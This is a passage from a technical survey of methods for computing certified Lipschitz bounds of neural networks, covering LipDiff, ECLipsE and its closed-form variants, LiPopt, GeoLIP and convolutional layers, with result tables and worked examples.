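| 50 | 20 | 49.7 | 118,628 | 0.38 | 12 s |
| 50 | 40 | 260.8 | 2,635,013 | 0.53 | 34 s |
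| 50 | 60 | 0.013 | 23.5 | over 15 min | 86 s |
| 50 | 100 | 46.5 | 10,623 | over 15 min | 328 s |

Xu and Sivaranjani call these estimates inadmissible and leave them out of their plots. On one network, LipDiff returned 118,628 and LipSDP-Neuron returned 0.38. The relaxation can't be the cause of this difference, since EP-LipSDP and LipSDP-Neuron have the same optimum. If the code is correct, LipDiff stopped very far from the optimum.

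The starting point is a likely cause, since a subgradient method that starts from a poor point may need far more steps than it was allowed. A run that began at the product bound and kept its best value should not have returned 1.72 or 2.6 million. Xu and Sivaranjani don't report their starting point or the number of steps. They list two different results for the network with 50 layers of 80 neurons, 5.32 and 5.51, which suggests some randomness in the run, perhaps in the initial multipliers.

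Poor scaling could explain why the errors were so large. In a deep network, the limit on how much each neuron's output can change includes the norms of all earlier layers as factors, so R contains the squares of partial product bounds. For 50 weight matrices, each with norm 1.2, the product bound is about 9,100, but R is at least 57 million. If the optimisation stops with the largest eigenvalue at 0.01 instead of 0, the penalty adds at least 287,000 to the bound, more than 30 times the product bound.

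The results in the table fit this explanation. On the three networks with product bounds above 40, LipDiff's result was more than 10,000 times the product bound. On the other five, whose product bounds were below 5, the factor ranged from 1.7 to 156. The network with the smallest product bound had the factor of 156, so the match is not perfect, but R also depends on partial products, which can be large even when the full product is small.

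If scaling is the cause, a simple remedy is to divide every weight matrix by its norm, solve the program, and multiply the result by the product bound. This works because LipSDP's bound changes in proportion to each weight matrix. R is then at most 2 plus the number of hidden neurons, or about 2,000 for the network with the worst result. Xue and colleagues found that scaling the weights also helped their interior-point solver on large problems.

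The nearest thing to a reply is the 2026 paper on feedback systems, which shares an author, Bin Hu, with the LipDiff paper but does not mention the 2024 test. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses both LipDiff and ECLipsE to bound the amplification of disturbances in a feedback loop, again with 50 neurons per layer. These are the results for the simpler of its two synthetic systems:

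| Layers | Amplification bound using ECLipsE | Amplification bound using LipDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.86 | 7.40 |
| 40 | 7.89 | 7.44 |
| 60 | 7.39 | 7.14 |
| 80 | 7.56 | 7.28 |
| 100 | 7.67 | 7.35 |

In this test, the calculation uses no information about the network except its Lipschitz bound, and a smaller Lipschitz bound gives a smaller amplification bound. LipDiff must therefore have found a tighter Lipschitz bound than ECLipsE on all five networks. These are about as deep and wide as the networks on which LipDiff failed in 2024, so it can work at that size. This result doesn't establish why LipDiff failed earlier, because the networks and possibly the settings were different.

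LipDiff ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop when the network had 5,000 layers. That network has only about 12.5 million weights, while the full LipSDP matrix would have more than 60 billion entries. The implementation probably stored much more than the method requires.

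## Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time: ECLipsE and its successors

Chordal-LipSDP and LipDiff optimise the multipliers of all layers together. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, works through the network from input to output and fixes each layer's multipliers before moving to the next, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. The result is always a certified bound, but it can be larger than LipSDP's because the multipliers chosen for an early layer may be a poor choice for later ones.

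### Eliminating one layer at a time

ECLipsE starts with an exact step. Divide LipSDP's matrix by ρ, where √ρ is the bound. The top-left block becomes the identity I, the last block contains W_KᵀW_K/ρ, and T_k now stands for layer k's multipliers divided by ρ. Completing the square in the terms that involve only Δx and a₁ gives

‖Δx‖² − 2ΔxᵀW₁ᵀT₁a₁ + 2a₁ᵀT₁a₁ = ‖Δx − W₁ᵀT₁a₁‖² + a₁ᵀM₁a₁

where M₁ = 2T₁ − T₁W₁W₁ᵀT₁. Some Δx always makes the square zero, so the whole expression is non-negative exactly when the part without Δx is. That part has the same layered form as before, with M₁ in place of I. Repeating the step for every hidden layer, a procedure called block Cholesky elimination, gives the chain

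M₀ = I

M_k = 2T_k − T_k · F_k · T_k, with F_k = W_k · M_(k−1)⁻¹ · W_kᵀ

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that LipSDP's condition, with strict inequalities, holds if and only if every M_k and the matrix M_(K−1) − W_KᵀW_K/ρ have only positive eigenvalues. For given multipliers, the smallest ρ is the largest eigenvalue of W_K · M_(K−1)⁻¹ · W_Kᵀ. Replacing LipSDP's condition with this chain of matrices loses no accuracy, and each matrix is only as large as one layer.

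Each matrix M_k also defines an ellipsoid. If the input moves by at most 1, the change a_k in the outputs of layer k satisfies a_kᵀM_ka_k ≤ 1, so it lies inside this ellipsoid. The next weight matrix maps the ellipsoid to another one, which contains the changes arriving at layer k + 1, and the largest eigenvalue of F_(k+1) is the square of its longest half-axis. The chain therefore tracks how large the change can be in each direction, whereas the product bound carries only a single radius from layer to layer.

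### The small program for each layer

Choosing all the T_k together to minimise ρ would be LipSDP again. ECLipsE instead chooses T₁, then T₂, and so on. When it reaches layer k, M_(k−1) is already known. It then looks for the diagonal matrix T_k that permits the largest number c for which

M_k − c · W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1)

has no negative eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of F_(k+1) is then 1/c, so this choice makes the longest change that can arrive at the next layer as short as possible.

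M_k contains products of the unknown multipliers, which a semidefinite program doesn't allow. A standard identity, the Schur complement, replaces the condition with one on a matrix twice as large, in which the unknowns appear linearly:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 2T_k − c · W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1) | T_k · F_k^(1/2) |
| **Second row** | F_k^(1/2) · T_k | I |

Here F_k^(1/2) is the matrix square root of F_k. For a layer of 100 neurons, the matrix has 200 rows, regardless of the network's depth.

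At the last hidden layer, 1/c equals ρ, so the final choice is the best possible given the earlier ones. A network with one hidden layer has no earlier choices, so ECLipsE solves the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron. The two methods' published bounds agree to three decimal places on all five such networks.

Two hidden layers are enough for the order to matter. Suppose W₁, W₂ and W₃ are diagonal, with entries (1, 1), (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). The network handles its two inputs separately and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product bound is 10. In the first small program, only the first neuron limits c, because W₂ multiplies its change by 10. The second neuron's multiplier t can be anything between 0.005 and 1.995 without affecting c. But the final bound is

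1 / √(2t − t²)

which is 1 at t = 1 and 10 at either end of the range. The second neuron becomes important only when W₃ shrinks the first one's contribution, and by then t is fixed. An interior-point solver tends to return a value well inside such a range, so the loss would probably be small here. Xu and Sivaranjani call the general loss unavoidable but minor, and their evidence that it is minor comes from experiments.

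ECLipsE also assumes that the activation's slope can fall to 0. A leaky ReLU satisfies the method's inequalities, but ECLipsE can't use the leaky ReLU's higher minimum slope. Xu and Sivaranjani removed this restriction in ECLipsE-Gen-Local, their 2025 method for local bounds.

### A formula instead of a program

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programming altogether. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier t, so M_k = 2tI − t²F_k. If σ_k is the largest eigenvalue of F_k, the smallest eigenvalue of M_k is 2t − t²σ_k. This is largest at

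t = 1/σ_k

and ECLipsE-Fast always uses that value. It keeps the longest axis of the layer's ellipsoid as short as one shared multiplier allows, but ignores what the next weight matrix will do to it.

With this choice, every eigenvalue of M_k lies between 1/σ_k and 2/σ_k. The lower limit ensures that the result never exceeds the product bound, and the upper limit means that each hidden layer can improve on it by a factor of at most √2. The earlier network with diagonal entries (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) has a true constant of 1 and a product bound of 100. For this network, ECLipsE-Fast returns 70.7 and ECLipsE returns 1.

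In Networks A and B, F₁ has the eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, −1) and 0 in the direction (1, 1). With equal multipliers t, the corresponding eigenvalues of M₁ are 2t − 2t² and 2t. Network A adds its neurons, so only the direction (1, 1) matters and ρ = 1/t. ECLipsE-Fast sets t = 1/2 and returns √2, about 1.41. ECLipsE can bring its bound closer to the true constant of 1 by moving t towards 1, but it can't reach t = 1 because 2t − 2t² must stay positive. Network B subtracts its neurons, so ρ = 1/(t − t²). This is smallest at t = 1/2, so both methods return 2, the formal constant.

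For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani derive these orders of growth for the running time:

| Method | Work | Effect of doubling the depth | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | n⁴m⁴ | ×16 | ×16 |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | ×2 | ×16 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | ×2 | ×8 |

ECLipsE therefore helps mainly with depth. A single very wide layer is as hard for it as for LipSDP.

### Tests on random networks

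Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on 40 random ReLU networks with 2 to 100 layers of 20 to 100 neurons, the collection on which LipDiff did so badly. They used a 12-core laptop and stopped any run after 15 minutes. With 80 neurons per layer, the normalised bounds and times were:

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7648 in 303 s | 0.7652 in 28 s | 0.881 in 0.05 s |
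| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 in 43 s | 0.864 in 0.06 s |
| 50 | over 15 min | 0.670 in 82 s | 0.823 in 0.09 s |
| 100 | over 15 min | 0.557 in 157 s | 0.751 in 0.14 s |

Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time loosened the bounds very little in these tests. At 20 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 0.05% above LipSDP-Neuron's, and the largest difference on any network that both methods finished was about 1%. ECLipsE-Fast's bounds were similarly close to those of LipSDP-Layer, which also uses one multiplier per layer. Sharing a multiplier across each layer therefore accounts for most of ECLipsE-Fast's extra looseness compared with ECLipsE, and choosing it by formula accounts for little.

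A second set of networks had 50 layers of up to 1,000 neurons, with a time limit of 30 minutes. The first row below comes from the original collection.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.716 in 102 s | 0.851 in 0.10 s |
| 150 | 0.744 in 388 s | 0.868 in 0.39 s |
| 200 | 0.773 in 1,387 s | 0.884 in 0.58 s |
| 300 | over 30 min | 0.897 in 1.3 s |
| 1,000 | not run | 0.912 in 16 s |

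Xu and Sivaranjani describe ECLipsE's running time as growing linearly with width, which is roughly true up to 100 neurons. From 100 to 200 neurons, the running time grew almost 14-fold, close to the 16-fold increase given by their formula. ECLipsE-Fast handled the widest network easily, but its bound for that network was only 9% below the product bound.

Both methods also did better than LipSDP split into blocks. At a width of 150, LipSDP-Neuron with blocks gave 0.758 in 451 seconds, slightly looser and slower than ECLipsE. LipSDP-Layer with blocks gave 0.873 in 93 seconds, while ECLipsE-Fast gave a slightly tighter bound in 0.39 seconds.

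The values from the same experiments for CPLip, the average over matrix products, can't be right. They make CPLip appear to be by far the most accurate method on small networks. With one hidden layer, CPLip is always at least half the product bound, but all five listed values are below half. Doubling them gives almost exactly the LipSDP-Layer bounds, so the calculation probably left out a factor of two.

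### What the random weights can show

Xu and Sivaranjani say they drew the weights from a normal distribution before scaling each matrix, but their results don't fit weights centred on zero. Their network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has only four inputs, so F₁ is zero in 96 of 100 directions. If the final weights were centred on zero, about 96% of the final weight vector's squared length would lie in those directions, where ECLipsE-Fast halves its contribution to ρ. The normalised bound should then be about 0.72, but the reported bounds give 0.93.

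Mostly positive weights would explain this. Each layer would then stretch one direction far more than any other, roughly the direction in which all neurons change together. This direction would be similar in successive layers, and more so in wider layers, where differences between individual weights average out. That would also explain why the bounds approach the product bound as the width grows.

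If all the weights were positive, these networks would be unusually easy to bound. Combettes and Pesquet's result for non-negative weights implies that the norm of the product of all the weight matrices would be a valid bound and would equal the formal constant. A close match between ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron on such networks is therefore weak evidence of how closely they would match on trained networks, in which positive and negative weights partly cancel.

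Xu and Sivaranjani also tested four networks trained on MNIST, with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, and found that all the methods gave very similar bounds. But those networks have only two hidden layers, so ECLipsE fixes multipliers too early only once. Few tests have measured how much accuracy it loses on deep trained networks.

### Other formulas for the multipliers

Syed and Hu showed in 2025 that ECLipsE-Fast is one member of a large family. Any diagonal T_k with positive entries gives a valid bound as long as

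T_k⁻¹ − ½F_k

has only positive eigenvalues. The task at each layer is then to find a diagonal matrix that exceeds ½F_k in this sense, and there are several cheap ways to do it. Syed and Hu propose four, each with an adjustable number c. Writing F_ij for the entries of F_k, they give neuron i these multipliers:

| Method | Multiplier of neuron i | Range of c |
|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-SN | c / σ_k | 0 to 2 |
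| ECLipsE-GC | c / Σ_j \|F_ij\| | 0 to 2 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | c · F_ii / Σ_j F_jj\|F_ij\| | 0 to 2 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 1 / (½F_ii + c·s) | above 1 |

ECLipsE-SN with c = 1 is ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC uses Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. ECLipsE-GCS uses a rescaled version of the same test. ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of ½F_k separately and computes the spectral norm s only for the rest of the matrix.

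The value c = 1 makes the ellipsoid's longest axis as short as possible, but Syed and Hu point out that this isn't the same as minimising the final bound. The best value depends on the weight matrices still to come. For Network A, ECLipsE-SN gives √(2/c), and for Network B it gives 2/√(c(2 − c)):

| c | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
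| 1.9 | 1.03 | 4.59 |

The two networks have the same first layer, so a rule based only on the first layer cannot give the best c for both. Syed and Hu use one c for the whole network and search for a good value, which is practical because each trial takes about as much computation as one run of ECLipsE-Fast. Every trial gives a valid bound, so the user can keep the smallest.

The freedom in c also makes ECLipsE-Fast tolerant of numerical error. If power iteration underestimates σ_k by 5%, the multiplier is slightly too large, which is equivalent to using a c of about 1.05. The bound is still valid if the program computes M_k from that same multiplier. Only the last norm, which gives ρ, must not be underestimated. With the product bound, an underestimate in any layer can make the result invalid.

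Separate multipliers for each neuron can also compensate for poor scaling. The earlier network with badly scaled weights computes 20·ReLU(x), so its true Lipschitz constant is 20. ECLipsE-Fast returns 72.8 for this network, while ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 returns 28.4.

Syed and Hu tested their formulas on the MNIST networks of Xu and Sivaranjani and on random networks from the same generator, with 100 neurons per layer:

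| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 200 neurons | 19.66 | 19.29 | 20.58 | 19.28 | 19.04 |
| MNIST, 400 neurons | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 50 layers | 39.53 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 44.50 | 39.48 |
| Random, 100 layers | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

ECLipsE-Shift was best on the MNIST networks, where it lowered the bound by 3% to 8%. ECLipsE-GC was best on the random networks, where it lowered the bound by 9% at 100 layers, but its bounds were worse than those of ECLipsE-Fast on the wider MNIST networks. ECLipsE-GC also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because summing the entries of a row takes less computation than finding a singular value. For ECLipsE-SN, c = 1.3 lowered the bounds on the MNIST networks but raised them on the random ones, so the results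 for random networks use c = 1.

These gains recover only part of the accuracy lost by using the formulas. For a 100-layer random network of this width, ECLipsE gave a bound of 57.73. ECLipsE-Fast gave 74.57 in both papers, so this was probably the same network, in which case ECLipsE-GC closed about 40% of the gap between those two bounds. A similar comparison for MNIST is less certain. ECLipsE returned 17.88 for an MNIST network of the same shape in the rescaling test of *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, but that network may have been trained separately.

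### Using the bounds in a feedback loop

A smaller Lipschitz bound is useful only if it improves the guarantee that someone needs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, published in September 2026, measures this for loops in which a neural network receives a machine's state and acts on the machine. The amplification bounds quoted earlier are bounds on the incremental gain. If two runs of the loop start in the same state but receive different disturbances, the gain limits how large the difference between their outputs can be relative to the difference between their disturbances, so a smaller bound is a stronger guarantee. Both differences are measured as the square root of a sum of squares over time.

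The paper compares two ways to use the methods. A small-gain analysis, which produced the earlier results, uses only the network's Lipschitz bound. The coupled analysis keeps more information: it takes the multipliers for all but the last layer from ECLipsE or another Lipschitz method, eliminates those layers with the same kind of chain as above, and then optimises the last layer's multipliers together with the description of the machine. It then adjusts how it weights different directions of the network's input and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. The size of the remaining programs depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on depth.

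For the simpler of two synthetic systems, with 50 neurons per layer, the certified gains were:

| Lipschitz method | Small gain, 20 layers | Coupled, 20 layers | Small gain, 5,000 layers | Coupled, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-SN | 10.75 | 8.60 | 10.61 | 8.52 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 7.75 | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| ECLipsE | 7.86 | 6.88 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| LipDiff | 7.40 | 6.51 | out of memory | out of memory |

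The full program, which optimises everything together, certified a bound of 6.48 at 20 layers. At 5,000 layers, only the closed-form bounds produced an answer. Among these, ECLipsE-GC's result was 28% lower than ECLipsE-SN's in the small-gain analysis.

The paper also studies a simulated spacecraft docking with another. A conventional controller steers it, a tanh network with two layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and the thrusters may be up to 5% stronger or weaker than commanded. The gain here measures how strongly a disturbance in thrust affects position and velocity. The full program certified a gain of 1.15. With the small-gain analysis, the results ranged from 2.10 for ECLipsE-SN to 1.79 for LipDiff, and ECLipsE gave 1.96. The coupled analysis lowered the gain to 1.48 for ECLipsE-SN, 1.38 for ECLipsE and 1.23 for LipDiff.

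For the spacecraft, changing the type of analysis lowered the gain more than using a tighter Lipschitz method. Relative to the small-gain result for ECLipsE-SN, switching to LipDiff lowered the gain by 15%, while switching to the coupled analysis lowered it by 30%. In the simpler synthetic system at 20 layers, LipDiff gave the larger reduction, 31% compared with 20% for the coupled analysis.

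## Bounds for changes measured in the maximum norm

Many attacks on image classifiers limit how far each pixel may change, which is a limit in the maximum norm. LipSDP and its faster variants work only in the Euclidean norm, so a maximum-norm bound requires either converting their results or using a method designed for the maximum norm.

### What conversion costs

If each of n inputs changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change is √n·ε in the worst case, so the conversion factor is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

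The accuracy lost in this conversion depends on the gradient. For a network with one output, the Euclidean constant is the largest length of the gradient, while the maximum-norm constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of its entries. If all n entries are equally large, the sum is exactly √n times the length and the conversion loses no accuracy. If the output depends on a single pixel, the sum equals the length, and the converted bound is 28 times too large for a 784-pixel image.

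For example, a network with four hidden neurons can compute

f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

which is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Its Lipschitz constant is 2 in both norms. LipSDP finds the Euclidean value exactly, but conversion raises it to 2√2, or about 2.83. The opposite substitution can be just as costly: *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that methods that replace a Euclidean ball of inputs with the box around it can lose a factor of up to √n.

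The product bound also has a maximum-norm version, in which the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For the four-neuron network, this bound is 2 · 4 = 8. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends CPLip, Combettes and Pesquet's average over matrix products, from the Euclidean norm to every norm of this kind. For the same network, the maximum-norm version of that average is 4.

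### LiPopt: maximising a polynomial

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which bounds the maximum-norm constant directly. The sum of the absolute gradient entries is the largest value of t·∇f over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. LiPopt replaces each activation slope in the gradient with an unknown s between 0 and 1, which turns t·∇f into a polynomial in t and s. The polynomial's degree is the number of weight matrices, and its maximum is the formal constant. The original proof requires a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU, but Wang and colleagues show that the same maximum is a valid bound for ReLU networks.

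For Network A the polynomial is t(s₁ − s₂). With r = (1 + t)/2, the identity

1 − t(s₁ − s₂) = r(1 − s₁) + (1 − r)s₁ + r·s₂ + (1 − r)(1 − s₂)

proves that it never exceeds 1, because r, s₁ and s₂ all lie between 0 and 1 and so no term on the right can be negative.

LiPopt searches for such identities by writing a bound λ minus the polynomial as a weighted sum of products, where each factor is either an unknown or 1 minus an unknown. Matching coefficients gives linear equations, so finding the smallest λ for which all the weights can be non-negative is a linear program. LiPopt-k allows up to k factors per product. Increasing k never raises the bound, and the bounds converge to the formal constant as k grows. The smallest usable k is the number of weight matrices.

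The bound can be poor at that lowest level. For one hidden layer, LiPopt-2 returns at least half the sum of |incoming weight × outgoing weight| over all paths from an input to the output. Its constraints link only two unknowns at a time, so they allow every product tᵢ·sⱼ to be ½ or −½, whichever raises the total, even if no single choice of t and s gives all these values at once. The four-neuron network has eight paths of weight 1, and LiPopt-2 returns 4, twice the true constant.

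Higher levels quickly become too large. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at k = 2 and 930 million at k = 3. Sparse connections make the program manageable. LiPopt groups each neuron in the last hidden layer with every input and earlier neuron that has a path to it, and multiplies only unknowns from the same group. In a convolutional network, where each neuron is connected to a small patch of the previous layer, a group's size grows with the cube of the depth, regardless of image size. For irregular sparse networks, the bounds are still valid but may no longer converge to the formal constant.

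Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of its weights without reducing its accuracy. These are the results for the output for the digit 8:

| Method | Maximum-norm bound |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient among 50,000 samples (a lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial | 98.8 |
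| Product bound | 691.5 |

The true constant is at least 84.2, so LiPopt-4 is at most 5% too high. But this result depends on the pruning. Wang and colleagues tried LiPopt-3 on a fully connected MNIST network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, and the software projected a running time of at least 200 hours.

LiPopt can't go below the formal constant, because it lets every slope vary freely. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) describes the ReLU's slope u exactly. If z is the neuron's input, the conditions u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0 force u to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. Because z depends on the biases, this formulation can exclude combinations of slopes that no input produces. It allows both slopes at z = 0, however, and so still gives 2 for Network B. Chen and colleagues relax the problem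 to a hierarchy of semidefinite programs over a bounded region, and their "global" results cover inputs between −10 and 10. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, their second-order program gave a bound of 14.56 in 3.4 hours, compared with a lower bound of 9.69 from sampling. LiPopt-3 ran out of memory on the same 8 GB laptop.

### GeoLIP and Grothendieck's inequality

GeoLIP, the tool of Wang and colleagues, relaxes the search over activation patterns in a way that comes with a proved limit on the error. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, multiply each neuron's weight vector by its outgoing weight, and let the results be the columns of a matrix A. If y lists the neurons' states (1 for on, 0 for off), the gradient is Ay, and the formal constant in the maximum norm is

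max ‖Ay‖₁ over all y with entries 0 or 1

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

GeoLIP first rewrites this problem using only signs. The sum of absolute values is the largest value of xᵀAy over all vectors x with entries 1 or −1. Each state yⱼ becomes (1 + σⱼ)/2, where σⱼ is also 1 or −1. Replacing the remaining 1 by another sign τ does not change the maximum, because flipping all the signs at once leaves the expression the same. The task is then to maximise

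½ Σ Aᵢⱼ · xᵢ(σⱼ + τ)

in which every term is a product of two signs.

The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector, and each product of signs with the inner product of the two vectors. The inner products form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, so the relaxed problem is a semidefinite program. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed maximum is at least the formal constant.

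The four-neuron network shows what this can cost. Its neurons come in opposite pairs, and the sign problem reduces to maximising

x₁σ₁ + x₁σ₂ + x₂σ₁ − x₂σ₂

With signs the maximum is 2. With unit vectors in a plane, each of the four terms can reach 1/√2, so GeoLIP returns 2.83.

Grothendieck's inequality, which Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956, limits this excess for matrices of every size. The maximum over vectors is at most K_G times the maximum over signs. Nobody knows the exact value of K_G, but it is below 1.783. For the Euclidean norm, a related inequality gives a factor of √(π/2), about 1.253. Wang and colleagues thus proved, for one hidden layer:

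| Norm of the input change | Lower limit on the result | Upper limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | formal constant | 1.783 × formal constant |
| Euclidean | formal constant | 1.253 × formal constant |

Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed an equivalent program for the maximum norm in 2018, but as a heuristic without such a guarantee.

Neither factor applies to the true constant. For Network B, the formal constant is 2 and the true constant is 1. No fixed factor could hold, because biases can make the neurons cancel completely, so that the true constant is 0 while the formal constant is large. However, the two constants are equal for almost any choice of weights if the hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs and the inputs can take any value, including pixel values that no real image has.

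Probably no fast method can achieve a better factor. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that improving on √(π/2) is NP-hard for the underlying matrix problem. Giving every neuron an opposite twin, as in the four-neuron network, turns any such problem into a formal constant, so the hardness result also applies to the formal constant. They also cite a corresponding result for K_G that depended on the unique games conjecture, which was unproved at the time. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI has since released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean.

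### The link to LipSDP

Every semidefinite program has a dual, a second program that has the same optimum under mild conditions. Wang and colleagues proved that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of their relaxation for one hidden layer and the Euclidean norm. LipSDP therefore has the same guarantee of 1.253, which isn't apparent from its derivation from slope inequalities.

LipSDP and the Euclidean version of GeoLIP gave identical bounds on five MNIST networks, but with 256 hidden neurons, LipSDP took 758 seconds and GeoLIP took 4.1 seconds. This version of GeoLIP uses a matrix with one row per hidden neuron plus one extra row, while LipSDP's matrix also has a row for each of the 784 inputs.

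For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues start from the LipSDP side. They keep its slope inequalities for every layer and add the condition Δxⱼ² ≤ 1 for each input, with its own multiplier τⱼ ≥ 0. The program then finds the smallest ζ for which

2Δf + Σ τⱼ(1 − Δxⱼ²) + (weighted slope inequalities) ≤ ζ

always holds, and the bound is ζ/2. If all the τⱼ are equal, the conditions on the inputs combine into one condition on the Euclidean length, ‖Δx‖² ≤ n, and the result is LipSDP's bound times √n. GeoLIP's bound is therefore never larger than the converted one. It is smaller when some inputs matter more than others, because the program can give them different multipliers.

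### Measured bounds

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on fully connected MNIST networks with one hidden layer, again for the digit 8. The LipSDP column below gives their Euclidean bounds multiplied by 28, assuming both sets of results are for the same networks.

| Hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LipSDP × 28 | LiPopt-2 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 182.9 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
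| 16 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 246.4 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 64 | 253.89 | 287.60 | 352.0 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
| 128 | 266.22 | 346.27 | 425.7 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 256 | 306.98 | 425.04 | 520.5 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |

For 8 and 16 neurons, Wang and colleagues also computed the formal constant by checking every pattern. It equals the sampled lower bound, so it is also the true constant. GeoLIP's bound is about 6% higher. At 256 neurons, GeoLIP took 71 seconds and LiPopt-2 took 45 minutes.

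For MNIST, the converted bounds in the table are only 22% to 33% looser than GeoLIP's, and from 16 neurons upwards they are tighter than LiPopt-2's. These results don't support the view of Latorre and colleagues and Wang and colleagues that converted bounds are too loose to be useful. A likely reason for the small gap is that the gradients of these networks are spread over many pixels. If the entries of a gradient resembled independent draws from a normal distribution, conversion would loosen the bound by about 25%. The gap may be much larger for pruned networks, in which fewer pixels matter. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* reports that a direct semidefinite bound was clearly tighter than the converted one on MNIST networks with MaxMin activations.

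*HiQ-Lip* repeated the comparison in 2025 on newly trained networks, with similar results. GeoLIP's bound was 9% above the formal constant with 8 neurons and 5% above it with 16. With 256 neurons, HiQ-Lip's estimate was 448.89 in 45 seconds, with its quantum hardware simulated on an ordinary computer, and GeoLIP's was 449.60 in 99 seconds. HiQ-Lip's estimates are not certified bounds, because its heuristic search can stop short of the maximum and return too small a number. For networks with four or more weight matrices, it also reduces the estimate by an unproven correction factor.

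In deeper networks the gap between GeoLIP and sampling widens. Wang and colleagues used 64 neurons in each hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | Product bound | GeoLIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 9,024 | 121 s |
| 6 | 1,168.8 | 5,156.5 | 14.2 million | 284 s |
| 7 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 82.4 million | 330 s |

With seven hidden layers, GeoLIP's bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the product bound but still more than seven times the sampled value. This remaining gap may arise because sampling missed the steepest inputs, the formal constant is far above the true one, or the relaxation is loose, but the experiment doesn't show which. The proof based on Grothendieck's inequality doesn't extend to networks with more than one hidden layer, because each term of the polynomial then multiplies three or more unknowns instead of two. Wang and colleagues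 leave open whether GeoLIP has a guaranteed approximation factor, independent of the network, in these deeper cases.

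## Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, whose weight matrices are far larger than the kernels that define them. Methods for dense layers work with the whole matrix, so they run out of memory on convolutional networks of ordinary size.

### A small kernel and an enormous matrix

A convolutional layer receives a stack of images, called channels, and slides a small window across them. At each position it multiplies the pixels in the window by a fixed set of weights, the kernel, and adds up the results to get one output pixel.

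A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3-by-3 window has 64 · 64 · 9 = 36,864 weights. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the layer maps 65,536 inputs to as many outputs. Its full matrix has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB in 32-bit arithmetic. More than 99% of the entries are zero, and the rest are copies of the same 36,864 weights.

For a network with two such layers and a ReLU in between, LipSDP's matrix has 131,072 rows. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, by Yusuf Sulehman and Tingting Mu, limits LipSDP to 1,400 rows on a machine with 120 GB of memory. The pixels of a 37 by 37 grey image take up 1,369 of those rows, before any hidden neurons are counted.

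Some researchers rearrange the kernel into a small matrix, here 64 by 576, and use its spectral norm instead. This can underestimate the layer's norm. For a 2-by-2 kernel of ones, the small matrix has a norm of 2. But raising every input pixel by 1 raises every output pixel away from the border by 4, so the layer's norm is close to 4 on a large image.

### Gram iteration, one frequency at a time

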